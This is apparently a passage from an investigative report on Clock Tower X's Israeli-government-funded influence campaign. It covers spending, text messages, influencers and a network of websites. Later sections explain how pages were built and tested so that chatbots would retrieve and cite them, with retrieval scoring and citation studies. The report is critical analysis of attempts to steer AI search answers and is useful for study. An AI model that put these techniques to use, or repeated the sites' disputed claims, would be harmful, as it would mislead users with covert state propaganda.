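No known filing states how much of the money is for chatbot work. The first agreement sets one monthly fee for everything, the second lists only an advertising budget separately, and the third labels every payment digital advertising. It is therefore wrong to say that Israel is spending $46.5 million on influencing chatbots.

The Intercept found that Clock Tower X had passed on $13 million of the $15 million to other firms. About $6 million, almost half of the money passed on, went to SparkFire Technologies, an AI company that sends text messages. Portman Road Strategies, a firm run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, received just under $5 million for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. Over $500,000 went to a Salem subsidiary for ads, and close to $500,000 to Three Tech, a software developer.

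On these figures, the websites were probably a small part of the spending up to May 2026, but their exact cost is unclear because the people who worked on them may have been paid under other headings. Fourteen of the 18 people on Clock Tower X's team work for Convergence Media, another firm led by Shields, and the Examiner reported that Convergence staff helped to set up the sites. Some of Portman Road's consulting money may have covered their work.

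The team has grown since then. The U.S. Department of Justice lists eight short-form registrations, which FARA requires from individuals who work on such a contract, filed between 18 May and 31 July 2026. The forms do not show whether the new people write web pages, buy ads or do something else.

### Text messages

Americans began receiving the text messages in November 2025. SparkFire's software can hold a personal conversation, analyze the replies and store the results to tailor later messages. The senders called themselves Friends for Peace or Partners in Peace, asked people for their views on Israel, promoted it as an American ally and sent links to Clock Tower X's websites and videos. One of the videos dismissed reports of bombing and starvation in Gaza as "all fabricated content". In August 2025, a senior UN official had told the Security Council that more than half a million people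 there faced starvation, destitution and death.

SparkFire advertises a "conversion rate" of 45% in its own marketing. A conversion can be any action the sender wants, such as a click or a reply, so the figure does not show that anyone changed their mind about Israel, though The Intercept took it to suggest that almost half of the recipients were persuaded. SparkFire says it can reach millions of people, but the number of recipients is unknown. The sites' low traffic suggests that few recipients followed links to them, though many of the messages may have linked to videos instead.

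Each website has a notice at the bottom of the page naming Clock Tower X and the State of Israel. A lawyer who specializes in FARA told Responsible Statecraft anonymously that the text messages should have one too, because the public has a right to know who is contacting them. A recipient who saw only the name Friends for Peace would have had no reason to suspect that a foreign government was behind the message.

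### Salem Media and other firms close to Parscale

Salem owns a large radio network and conservative websites such as PJ Media and RedState. Its programs include shows by Hugh Hewitt, Larry Elder and Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law. These outlets give Parscale a direct route to the conservative audience that Israel wants to keep. Like Parscale, Ashley Evdokimo has a role at both companies. She became Salem's vice president for communications in September 2025 and registered as a foreign agent for Israel a month later.

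The contract calls for Clock Tower X to build Israel's messages into Salem's output, but the known payments are for advertising. A talking point in a host's own commentary is much harder to spot than an ad, and there is no public record of which Salem programs, if any, have included such material under the contract. Salem did not answer Responsible Statecraft's questions about how it would present the messages or whether it would be paid for them.

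Parscale was both a contractor spending Israel's money and an executive of Salem, which received some of it. Parscale's AI company Eyesover, which shares Clock Tower X's address in Medina, Ohio, also received money from the contract. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and clients often accept such arrangements. But the payments are a poor guide to what worked, because Parscale had reasons other than results to choose some of these firms. Neither he nor the companies replied to The Intercept.

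### Influencers

Time magazine reported on 14 July 2026 that the campaign also paid social media influencers. According to Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026), which summarizes Time's investigation, three people familiar with the effort said that influencers received suggested wording in private group chats and earned more when their posts reached more people. One influencer, Eyal Yakoby, confirmed that he was paid to combat antisemitism online but said he had never taken money to promote a view he did not already hold.

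The more serious allegation was about American policy towards Iran. After the United States and Iran reached a temporary ceasefire deal on 17 June, a senior US official noticed that several pro-Trump influencers had posted nearly identical criticism of it, and thought the posts looked coordinated. Some officials worried that a campaign to keep conservatives supporting Israel was now working against the president. Parscale said he had never "funded, organized or participated in any effort to undermine President Trump". The similar wording is reasonable evidence of a common source, but it does not identify the source or show that anyone paid for those particular posts.

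Israel has other influencer programs, too. For one called the Esther Project, Havas hired another firm, Bridges Partners, which had a $900,000 contract in 2025 to pay 14 to 18 influencers. Reports that Israel pays influencers about $7,000 a post are about that program, not Clock Tower X.

The stated purpose of Parscale's contract in the filings is to combat antisemitism. A foreign ministry official told Time that another aim was to stop young conservatives from turning away from Israel, and Parscale acknowledged this. That aim explains the emphasis on Gen Z and Salem better than the stated purpose does.

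### Israeli disappointment and American opinion

By the summer of 2026, at least one Israeli official was unhappy with the results. "We're angry with Brad Parscale," the official told Time anonymously, according to The Yeshiva World's *Israel Paid Trump’s Former Campaign Manager $1.5 Million A Month*. The official complained that Israel had paid him a lot of money and things had only got worse. But the government's decisions suggest it did not share this view. Six weeks earlier, Havas had agreed on Israel's behalf to pay Clock Tower X three times the original monthly rate.

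Shayovich had tried to lower expectations in December 2025, when he wrote that nine months of Project 545 could not fundamentally change public opinion. Avi Cohen-Scali, the director-general of another Israeli ministry involved in such work, has admitted that he is unsure how to measure success and falls back on figures such as impressions, which can be high even while public opinion of Israel worsens.

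American opinion moved against Israel. In a Pew Research Center survey that Axios cited in April 2026, 60% of Americans had an unfavorable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. Among Republicans aged 18 to 49, a group the campaign was meant to win back, 57% had an unfavorable view in March 2026. A Gallup poll published in February found that more Americans sympathized with the Palestinians than with the Israelis.

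The polls are consistent with a campaign that failed, but also with one that slowed the decline. Support for Israel was falling before Clock Tower X started work. Among Republicans under 50, the share who viewed Israel favorably fell by 15 points in the three years to March 2025, to below 50%. The campaign was also absent for about six months of the year between Pew's two surveys, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran towards the end of that year. The war could easily hide the effect of a few websites or text messages.

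Israel was also paying for much other publicity. The Intercept put Israel's public diplomacy budget for 2026 at $730 million, so even the full $46.5 million would be about 6% of it. A national poll doesn't record what each person saw, so it can't separate the effect of Parscale's ads from that of other contractors' ads, or the effect of a chatbot's answer from that of a TikTok video.

The text messages would have been the easiest part to test. Clock Tower X could have sent them to randomly chosen people on a list, then surveyed everyone on the list. A difference between those who received the messages and those who didn't would be good evidence of an effect, even if support for Israel fell in both groups. A similar test for chatbots would need an AI company to exclude the network's sites from searches for some users but not others.

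## The websites launched from October 2025

Clock Tower X started publishing its websites in October 2025, a month after it registered as Israel's agent. By March 2026 it had at least 11, which the Washington Examiner named in its report on the network. None has Israel in its name, and each presents itself as a separate project with its own subject. The last column of the table gives the latest month in which a filing or press report shows the site in use. For Econora and Compassion Pulse, the only such evidence is a link from Fact Signal.

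| Site | Theme | Example or slogan | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyvia | Benefits of the Israeli alliance for Americans | An article favoring a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel | October 2026 |
| Paxpoint | Israel as a country that seeks peace | An article on Israel's gas deal with Egypt | June 2026 |
| Fact Signal | Rebuttals of Israel's critics, presented as fact-checking | An article disputing reports of famine in Gaza | May 2026 |
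| Econora | Trade and investment | "Building Prosperity Through US and Israel Economic Partnership" | May 2026 |
| Innovascope | Israeli technology | An article on Israeli AI in the war with Iran | May 2026 |
| Compassion Pulse | Aid and the human cost of war | An article on Israel's coordination of aid convoys | May 2026 |
| Culturavia | Cultural and religious ties | An article on Christians in Israel | July 2026 |
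| Cognitura | Radicalization and recruitment by extremists | An article linking American activists to China | May 2026 |
| Justorium | Law and accountability | An article accusing Wikipedia of bias against Israel | June 2026 |
| Feeding You Fiction | Rebuttals of Israel's critics, mostly in videos | A logo with a skull | March 2026 |
| Truth About Iran | Criticism of Iran | An advertisement about Iranian threats to Americans | April 2026 |

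### Why the counts differ

Axios counted nine websites in April 2026, a month after the Examiner had found 11. Axios probably left out Feeding You Fiction and Truth About Iran, as a page on Fact Signal, one of the sites, suggests. Clock Tower X's *A Palestinian Pattern of Backing the Wrong Side* (2026), published there, ends with links to eight sister sites, which are all the others on the Examiner's list except those two. The links apparently appear under the heading "Friends for Peace", a name also used in the campaign's text messages.

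Poulson had also counted nine in early 2026, but his list of "brands" included Feeding You Fiction and a video channel called Allies for Peace, and left out Cognitura and Compassion Pulse. Compassion Pulse already existed, since Clock Tower X had filed an article from the site, *Aid Convoys and Civilian Protection* (2025), on 29 December. Allies for Peace later had a web page too, which Clock Tower X filed on 2 June 2026 and which asks visitors for their name, email address and phone number. Counting that page as a site would bring the total to 12.

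The figure of ten comes from Drop Site's July investigation and also appears in a Portuguese version, Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026). Drop Site may have left out one of the Examiner's 11 sites, or one may have closed.

Allyvia was still online on 2 October 2026, according to YAC News. The evidence for the other sites is older, but they may still be online too. Clock Tower X was filing new material in August, and its payment schedule ran until the end of October.

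### Output and readers

Drop Site reported that the network published "hundreds of blog posts" between October 2025 and July 2026. Even 900 posts over those ten months would average only about three a day across all the sites, compared with an estimated 10,000 articles a day from the Pravda network.

Clock Tower X sends the U.S. Department of Justice numbered batches of the material it distributes, which give a rough idea of its pace. It had reached number 98 by the end of December 2025, 131 by 26 March and 137 by 29 May. Filings then picked up. The department lists 16 for July alone, and number 170 arrived on 2 August. One batch can contain several articles and another only an ad or a sign-up form, so these numbers are not article counts. Material can also be filed weeks after it was distributed. An email from 22 April reached the department on 29 May.

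Most of the sites average a few hundred unique visitors a month. At 500 visitors each, the 11 sites together would have about 5,500 a month, while the original contract promised at least 50 million ad impressions. When Poulson looked, the video on Allyvia's homepage had 364 views, and the most popular video on the Allies for Peace channel had about 8,900.

Drop Site concluded from the low traffic that the sites' main audience was not human. Parscale's statements about chatbots support this, but low traffic alone would be weak evidence, since many websites made for people have few readers. Some pages were clearly meant for people. Innovascope offers a newsletter, and Paxpoint has a "Get Involved" page. But the firm doesn't seem to have put much care into these features. In June 2026, according to the copy that Clock Tower X filed, Paxpoint's footer still had the link to the placeholder phone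 number 123-456-7890 that was there in March.

### The footer

Each site has a notice at the bottom of its pages with the words "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel" and "Additional information is available at the Department of Justice, Washington, DC." American law requires the notice. It is accurate and easy to understand, but readers have to reach the end of the page to see it. Fact Signal's famine article is six pages long when printed, and the notice is below the links and the copyright line on the last page.

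Some of the filed copies also have the notice across the top of the first page. It may appear there on the live sites too, or Clock Tower X may have added it for the filing. Press accounts describe it only at the bottom.

Everything above the footer suggests an independent publisher. Cognitura calls itself a "Research & Education Platform", and Fact Signal has the line "Global Intelligence Hub" at the top of its pages and promises "credible sourcing and verifiable facts". Paxpoint's copyright notice names only Paxpoint.org. The steady praise of Israel might be a clue, but a visitor who reads only the first few paragraphs would otherwise have no reason to suspect that a government was involved.

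The notice is harder to find for someone using a chatbot. According to The Intercept, users would have to ask the chatbot for its sources, click through to the site and scroll to the bottom. If the chatbot already lists its sources, users still have to click through and scroll down.

Readers most need to know who funded a site when it writes about foreign influence. A Cognitura article from spring 2026 warns that networks with ties to China are behind protests against American AI data centers. It links these protests to anti-Israel activism and cites sources including Fox News, the Brookings Institution and an Israeli investigative outlet. The article acknowledges that claims about Chinese influence are controversial, but only its footer discloses that the Israeli government paid for it. Parscale told the Examiner that it was "not ironic to point out foreign disinformation while working to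 correct it".

### The shift to the Iran war

Before the war with Iran, the sites mostly covered Gaza and the benefits of the alliance with Israel. The December Compassion Pulse article was about Israel's coordination of aid convoys. In early February, Clock Tower X filed the Allyvia article on a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel. The article presented the facility as a way for American firms and agencies to spread their computing capacity across allied countries.

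The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. By 9 March, Clock Tower X had filed a Cognitura article attributing American protests against the war to established activist networks rather than a spontaneous public reaction. The Examiner found hundreds of pages of articles published in the first weeks of the war. The articles argued that the war was necessary and that Iran had provoked it, described human rights abuses in Iran, and suggested that American intervention could lead to democracy there. Truth About Iran was new at the time. Parscale said his team was correcting false Iranian claims that careless media had repeated.

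Paxpoint, the site about peace, also covered the war. An article filed on 26 March, less than four weeks after the bombing began, contrasted President Trump's interest in diplomacy with Iran's desire for confrontation. In May, Innovascope praised Israeli AI for helping to identify Iranian targets. The next month, Iran attacked Israel and Israel struck back. Clock Tower X's *Israel Had No Choice* (2026), a Justorium article dated 8 June, defended the Israeli response, arguing that doing nothing would have signaled weakness.

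The campaign also emailed this message directly to Americans. Clock Tower X's *This is how we keep America safe* (2026), sent by "The Truth about Iran" from an Allyvia address on 22 April, describes Iran as a threat to American families, uses the slogans "America First" and "Peace through Strength", and asks recipients to watch and share a new ad. It includes the notice about Israel. This was ordinary political advertising, and any effect on chatbots would have been incidental.

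The sites also continued to cover their other subjects. Fact Signal covered famine in Gaza again in May, Paxpoint wrote about disarming Hezbollah, and in July Clock Tower X filed a Culturavia article arguing that Christians fare much better in Israel than elsewhere in the Middle East.

### The article about Gaza's journalists

"The Reality Behind Gaza's 'Journalists': Terror Ties, Propaganda, and the Laws of War", one of the articles Drop Site singled out, claims that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organizations. It probably appeared on Fact Signal, where Drop Site found articles that portrayed killed journalists as Hamas terrorists.

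The Israeli military's Arabic-language spokesman, Adraee (2025), made a similar claim in October 2025, writing that "most of those they describe as journalists" were terrorists from Hamas, Islamic Jihad and other groups. He named several people, including Anas al-Sharif, an Al Jazeera correspondent whom Israel had killed that August.

The closest thing to statistical support is *About 60% of the Gazans classified as journalists and other media personnel*, a study by the Israeli Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center. According to The Media Line's *Study Says up to 60% of Gaza War Journalists Killed Were Affiliated*, the center examined 266 Palestinians identified as journalists or media workers who were killed in the war up to late November 2025. It concluded that about 60% had roles in Hamas, Islamic Jihad or other armed factions.

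Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show that most journalists in Gaza had such ties. The study covers only the dead, and Israel has deliberately targeted some journalists whom it accused of being militants. If those accusations were often correct, people with ties to armed groups would be overrepresented among those killed. The center also did not find such a role for more than 100 of the journalists and media workers killed.

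A bigger problem is that the center counted propaganda duties as "ties", alongside combat and command. Hamas governed Gaza and had its own media outlets, so some of the 60% may have been people whose only tie was a job at one of them. Under the laws of war, journalists are civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and producing propaganda does not normally count as direct participation. A single percentage for "terror ties" therefore combines people Israel could lawfully attack with people it could not.

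Press-freedom groups also dispute the evidence in individual cases. *Gazawood*, published by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), calls the accusations against Gaza's journalists "deadly" and criticizes Israel for making terrorism claims without sufficient proof. RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, warned that if the journalists were erased, only "propaganda against propaganda" would remain. *Where International Law Goes to Die*, an investigation by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories, found that Israel had obstructed inquiries into civilian deaths. It cited the Committee to Protect Journalists, which said Israel had held no one accountable for killing journalists, even in the most extreme cases.

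Some of the accusations may still be true. Some people who worked as journalists may also have belonged to armed groups, and the center reported that some Hamas-affiliated journalists had advance notice of the attack on 7 October 2023. But evidence about particular people does not support a claim about most journalists.

### The article about Hind Rajab

The other article casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl. On 29 January 2024 she was in a car with relatives trying to leave their part of Gaza City. Gunfire killed the others, and she spent hours on the phone with the Palestine Red Crescent, asking for someone to come and get her. The Red Crescent sent an ambulance with two paramedics and soon lost contact with them. Twelve days later, after Israeli forces had withdrawn from the area, relatives found Hind dead in the car. The paramedics' bodies were in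 the wrecked ambulance nearby.

The Israeli military said in February 2024 that a preliminary inquiry had found its troops were not near the car or within firing range of it. A Washington Post investigation that April contradicted this. Satellite images showed Israeli armored vehicles in the area that afternoon, and weapons experts told the newspaper that the damage to the ambulance was consistent with a round from an Israeli tank.

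Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, reconstructed the shooting with the audio investigators Earshot. They counted 335 bullet holes in the car. They also analyzed the gunfire in a recording of a phone call by Hind's 15-year-old cousin and concluded that the shots had probably come from an Israeli tank 13 to 23 meters away. At that distance, the crew should have been able to see children in the car.

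The exact sequence of events is open to legitimate question because the investigators worked from recordings, photographs and satellite images and had no access to the soldiers. But anyone who doubts that Israeli forces killed her has to explain the armored vehicles in the satellite images and the rate of fire on the recording, which the military did not do in its early denial.

News organizations around the world covered Hind Rajab's death, so the subject is far from a data void.

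### Invented facts, selective sources and argument

The Clock Tower articles filed with the Justice Department generally start from real events, unlike the Russian story about a Danish pilot who never existed. They have numbered footnotes, many citing established publications. Their main problem is what they leave out.

A Paxpoint article from March describes "a shift in the Arab world" towards Israel, based largely on posts by Dhahi Khalfan Tamim, a senior official in the United Arab Emirates who had called for closer ties with Israel and suggested that Gulf states leave the Arab League. One of its footnotes leads to a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz about the backlash to these remarks. The article never mentions the backlash, though it is the best evidence in the article's own sources against the shift.

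In Fact Signal's famine article, Clock Tower X argues that media and aid organizations reported famine before they had the data, treated projections as current fact, and ignored the role of Hamas in distributing aid. All four footnotes cite sources that defend Israel or dispute the famine reports: the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting, an Israeli security institute, the Israeli government, and an article in The Free Press called "The Gaza Famine Myth". The Fact Signal article's title and central argument closely resemble those of the HonestReporting piece. It doesn't link to any of the famine assessments it criticizes and contains no figures on food, malnutrition or deaths.

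The argument about projections has some basis. In March 2024 the IPC, the UN-backed system for classifying hunger crises, projected imminent famine in northern Gaza, and in June its reviewers found that the available evidence did not show that famine was occurring. But in August 2025 the IPC concluded that famine was under way in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. An article published nine months later that discusses only premature warnings misleads readers, even if its complaints about early headlines are all fair.

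Other articles are closer to opinion writing. The Fact Signal article on Palestinians "backing the wrong side" covers Yasser Arafat's perceived support for Saddam Hussein in 1990, renewed Palestinian ties with Bashar al-Assad in Syria, and statements of support for Iran in 2026. It includes some facts that complicate its argument, such as a call by Hamas for Iran to stop attacking its Gulf neighbors. The argument is weakest where it generalizes from the decisions of rival leaders over 35 years to a single "Palestinian pattern". Readers can judge it for themselves if they know who is making it.

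The campaign's videos went further than these articles and included the false claim that reports of bombing and starvation in Gaza were "all fabricated content". The most popular Allies for Peace video similarly asked whether the Gaza updates in people's feeds "weren't actually real". RSF describes such accusations of staging as a smear campaign and traces how pro-Israel accounts spread them under the labels "Gazawood" and "Pallywood".

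## How the pages were designed for chatbots

In April 2026, Parscale's team told Axios how it had designed the Clock Tower sites. The team worked with Market Brew, a search-modeling company that Parscale's firm invests in, and built a simulated AI platform to test whether it would pull material from the sites. They concluded that AI platforms are most likely to pick up text with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. The team also said that popular chatbots were already using the sites, but it would not release any data, and ChatGPT cited none of the sites when Axios ran its own search.

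### Market Brew's simulation

Axios did not describe how the simulated platform worked, but it was probably similar to what Market Brew already sold. In a July 2025 feature list, Market Brew (2025) describes a model search engine that it keeps adjusting to match the live results of engines such as Google. The model has 35 ranking factors. A customer can rewrite a paragraph or change a page's links, run the model again and see within hours whether the page would rank higher. Market Brew's web page *How It Works* makes the same claim about "LLM platforms".

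To imitate Google's AI summaries, the software turns each section of a page into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the section's meaning. It then compares that vector with the vector for a question. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder and chief technology officer, told marketers in a talk that AI search works the same way, according to Search Engine Land's *AI sees your brand as math, not messaging*. He said the system cuts pages into passages and evaluates each one separately. A chatbot may therefore retrieve one paragraph from deep in a long guide and ignore the rest.

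### Why a chatbot can find a site with few readers

A common measure of how well a passage fits a question is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector, p is the passage's vector, and |q| and |p| are their lengths. q · p is the first number in q times the first number in p, plus the second times the second, and so on. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, so the system treats the texts as having the same meaning. A score near 0 means the texts are barely related.

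Real vectors contain many numbers, such as the 300 in *A simple search engine from scratch*, a programmer's account of building a search tool for a blog. The example below uses invented passages and numbers, and its vectors have only three numbers each, which stand for food aid, border crossings and fighting. A user asks "How does food get into Gaza?", and the question's vector is (3, 4, 0). Every vector in the example has a length of 5, so each score is q · p divided by 25.

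| Invented passage | Vector | q · p | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small advocacy site, on how aid trucks pass through the crossings | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 0.96 |
| National newspaper, on fighting near a crossing | (0, 4, 3) | 16 | 0.64 |
| Encyclopedia, on food shortages during the war | (3, 0, 4) | 9 | 0.36 |

If the system keeps the two best passages, the model reads those from the advocacy site and the newspaper. The advocacy site comes first because its passage is about exactly what the user asked. The ranking does not take visitor numbers into account, so a site with a few hundred visitors a month can still be selected if it is in the search index.

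### Reputation and other ranking signals

Real systems use more than similarity. Suppose the system in the example also gives each site a reputation score, 0.1 for the advocacy site and 0.9 for the other two, and averages it with the similarity score. The newspaper then gets 0.77, the encyclopedia 0.63 and the advocacy site 0.53, so the model never reads the advocacy site. But if the system first picks the two most similar sites and uses reputation only to order them, the advocacy site stays in.

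In his talk, Stouffer described the second arrangement, in which links and quality count only after a passage has been retrieved. That would help an obscure publisher, but the evidence from live products is less favorable. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, analyzed 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about home internet and business software. They found that links from other websites helped predict which pages the engines retrieved, mostly for Gemini, but not which of the retrieved pages ChatGPT cited. This suggests that a site's reputation can affect whether its pages are retrieved.

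How much a website's authority matters seems to depend on the competition. Websites with more authority got more citations among large internet providers, but authority made no difference among little-known software vendors. ChatGPT also favored websites that its model could name without searching. At the same position in the search results, these sites had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. The Clock Tower sites were new, so they would have started without that advantage.

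### What a simulation can and cannot predict

A simulation like Market Brew's is useful for comparing drafts. If one version of a paragraph scores 0.6 against a likely question and another scores 0.8, the second will probably do better on any system that compares meaning. The simulation can also show when a page has drifted off topic. It is much less useful for predicting whether ChatGPT will cite the page.

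One reason is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what ChatGPT will search for. When Chen and Koudas sent it the same questions twice on one day, the two sets of search queries had only 2.7% in common, and the pages it cited had 15% in common. A model calibrated to Google would also learn the wrong ranking, because 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. Similarity of meaning helped predict how ChatGPT ranked pages, but the correlation was only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

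Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, tested how well an outsider with better tools could reconstruct ChatGPT's choice of sources. They put 80 questions to two versions of ChatGPT, 20 times each, and compared the citations with results from Google and from OpenAI's programming interface. Google and the interface together found only 28% of the pages that one version cited and 26% of those the other cited, but about half of the websites. A simulation may therefore be a fair guide to which sites ChatGPT might cite, but a poor guide to which articles it will cite.

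Calibration is even harder when a company reveals only the sources its chatbot cited. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that the "search results" field in Perplexity's programming interface, which appears to list everything the system considered, was identical to the citation list in every response its researchers had collected. They had to abandon an experiment that relied on a difference between the two lists.

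The simulated platform's result also depended on which other pages it could choose from. A page about aid convoys will do well against a few weak pages but may do badly against the archives of Reuters and Al Jazeera. Axios did not report which competing pages the strategists included.

### Which page features matter on live products

The term GEO comes from a 2024 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues. They rewrote web pages to make them more prominent in a model's answers, but they tested only the last stage, since the model was given a set of pages to use as sources. According to Chen and Koudas, a later benchmark found that most such rewriting methods were ineffective or harmful, while conventional search engine optimization still worked.

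A later study of live products, *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior* (2025), scored pages for quality and structure and compared the scores with citations by Brave, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. Pages that scored at least 0.70 and met at least 12 of the study's criteria had substantially higher citation rates. This is consistent with Market Brew's advice, but quality and structure may not be the cause, since well-known organizations tend to have both well-structured pages and many citations.

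Chen and Koudas dealt with this problem by comparing pages on the same website. They tracked the answers for 90 days and looked at the features GEO consultants recommend most often. The table shows the difference in citations between pages with and without each feature for the home internet questions.

| Feature | Comparing all websites | Comparing pages on the same website |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer section | +18.1% | −3.4% |
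| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Author information | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels (schema.org) | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The features look effective in the first comparison because they are more common on websites that get many citations anyway.

Among pages on the same website, those that matched the questions more closely still had more citations. A page whose best paragraph matched a question better by one standard deviation (roughly the difference between an average page and one that beats five out of six) had 15.5% more citations. The same difference in how well the title matched went with 14.1% more. On third-party websites, meaning those not run by the companies themselves, both effects were around 25%.

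These gains are modest. All the page features together accounted for 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same website, while a page's frequency and rank in ChatGPT's own search results accounted for 32%. On average, the search returned 26 pages for a question and ChatGPT cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

Chen and Koudas's study gives little support to Market Brew's three conclusions. Its closest measures to "solid sources" and "tightly organized" were outgoing links, headings and lists, and none had a reliable effect among pages on the same website. Among pages that ChatGPT had already retrieved, those with more headings did somewhat better at the same rank, and those with more lists did worse. The study did not measure tone. It is also a limited guide to Gaza because it covers English-language shopping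 questions, used small versions of the models, and shows only associations.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to what a publisher with a message would do. They published posts containing distinctive details and then questioned ten AI search platforms, six of them Chinese, for a week. Eight platforms, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, cited posts about a concept the researchers had made up, but only three cited posts that took a position on an already widely discussed matter of opinion.

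The two topics differed even more in the answers than in the citations. After a platform first cited the posts on the made-up concept, 32.2% of its answers contained their distinctive details. For the opinion topic the figure was 3.5%, and Perplexity, the only Western platform to cite the opinion posts, never repeated their details. Most questions about Gaza are much more like the opinion topic than the made-up concept.

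The choice of website also mattered. Liu and colleagues put these posts on popular publishing platforms that AI search already cited often. In a separate test on obscure places, they put up to 40 posts on a blog they hosted themselves, and no AI search platform cited any of them within a week. The Clock Tower sites are more like that blog than a popular publishing platform, although they have had months to get into search indexes.

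### The layout of the Clock Tower pages

Some of the network's pages follow the usual GEO advice closely. Paxpoint's *A Comprehensive Guide to Understanding Israel and Palestine* (2026), dated 19 July, opens with a question about why people confuse the two names and answers it in the next sentence with a definition. Short sections with headings follow, and many contain bullet points. In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an Allyvia page headed with a question that someone might well type into a chatbot, "What Does 'Open-Air Prison' Mean?" This doesn't prove that the simulation shaped the pages, because ordinary search optimization produces the same layout.

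The Paxpoint guide is weaker on sources. It mentions the UN's 1947 partition resolution but links the words "UN Partition Plan" to another Paxpoint page. In its sections on history, the West Bank, Gaza and settlements, all the links lead to Paxpoint or its sister sites. A reader, or a system that counted links without checking who owned the sites, could mistake these links for broad support.

The tone is mostly calm, which makes the disputed claims easy to miss. The guide states that the West Bank is widely regarded as occupied "even though this is not factual". In the next sentence, it acknowledges that most countries and major international bodies apply the law of occupation there. Chatbots retrieve passages, so someone who asks how Israel and Palestine differ might get the uncontroversial definition from the top of the page, and someone who asks about occupation might get the disputed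 claim.

Other pages don't follow the advice. A Compassion Pulse article that Clock Tower X filed in July ends with a series of one-sentence paragraphs, including "That future is achievable," which doesn't answer any likely question when read out of context.

Stouffer's theory may also help explain why the network has so many sites. He told marketers that AI systems locate a website by the average meaning of everything on it, so a site about one subject is easier to retrieve than one that covers unrelated subjects. Separate sites for law, technology and religion would fit that theory, but they would also make one publisher look like several. Parscale's team has not said which consideration mattered.

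### Publishers that block AI crawlers

A small site has a better chance of influencing chatbot answers if stronger competitors block AI crawlers, and many do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, as classified by the ratings organization Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

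These figures mix crawlers that collect training data with those that serve live search. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) looked only at blocks that affect search, and followed 8,082 news and media sites up to December 2025. The most factual outlets accounted for at least 85% of the sites blocking each chatbot. As these outlets blocked access, the average reliability of the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity fell. Only 484 sites blocked Claude at some point, compared with 2,613 for ChatGPT.

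However, Zhou and colleagues found that chatbots still sent most of their traffic to highly factual outlets. These outlets got between 61.5% and 70.9% of the traffic, depending on the chatbot, compared with 55.3% of the traffic from ordinary search. When an outlet blocked Perplexity, its traffic from the chatbot fell by almost half. Those readers went mainly to other large outlets that had not blocked it, and more often to reliable ones. Across all five chatbots in the study, the largest fifth of sites received about 95% of the traffic.

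Blocking has therefore probably helped a large, open outlet like Al Jazeera much more than a site like Paxpoint. But these findings are averages over all kinds of news, and in a data void, a single newspaper's decision to block could leave a partisan page as the best one available. Zhou and colleagues counted visits, so their study would also miss cases where a chatbot used a small site and nobody clicked the link.

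### Stouffer's argument about "eligible" facts

Stouffer told Axios it was a misconception that anyone could influence or persuade AI systems directly. He said structure and sourcing only make a client's facts "eligible" to be part of an answer. But Stouffer, who sells the software, made a bolder promise to marketers that if they controlled the average meaning of their content, they would control their visibility.

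He is right that publishing a page for retrieval does not alter the model, and that a chatbot's search must return a page before the chatbot can cite it. Chen and Koudas checked 22,315 pages that ChatGPT had cited in their repeat tests, and its search had returned every one of them first. But retrieval does not guarantee that a chatbot will repeat what the page says. Liu and colleagues published posts about a made-up product and found that platforms often cited the posts but rarely repeated their distinctive details.

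But an unchanged model can still give a different answer when it reads different sources. In the example about food aid, a chatbot that reads the advocacy site and the newspaper will probably describe the crossings, while one that reads the newspaper and the encyclopedia may write about shortages. Both answers could be accurate, but they would give the user different impressions of the same situation, which is the "framing" that Clock Tower X's contract calls for.

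The order of the sources can also affect which ones a chatbot cites. Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders. The model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such pattern.

The word "facts" is also misleading, because content does not have to be true to be eligible. Liu and colleagues got a made-up concept into the answers of live products. A well-organized falsehood can pass the same tests of structure and similarity as a well-organized fact, unless the system checks it some other way.

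The information a model already has limits how much these pages can change its answers. Among the obscure software vendors, the odds that ChatGPT would name a company were about 40 times higher when it cited an independent page that mentioned the company. Among the large internet providers, about which the model already had plenty of information, the odds were only about four times higher. If political subjects work the same way, which nobody has shown, a Clock Tower page would have little effect on an answer about whether Israel and Hamas are at war, but more on one about a UN official or local charity about which the model has little information.

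## Tests of whether chatbots cited the sites, March 2026 onward

Three news outlets have published tests of whether chatbots cite the Clock Tower sites. Two of them, in March and April 2026, got no citations. Drop Site News got citations in July from two chatbots that the earlier reports did not mention.

| Date | Tester | Chatbot | Question | Tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
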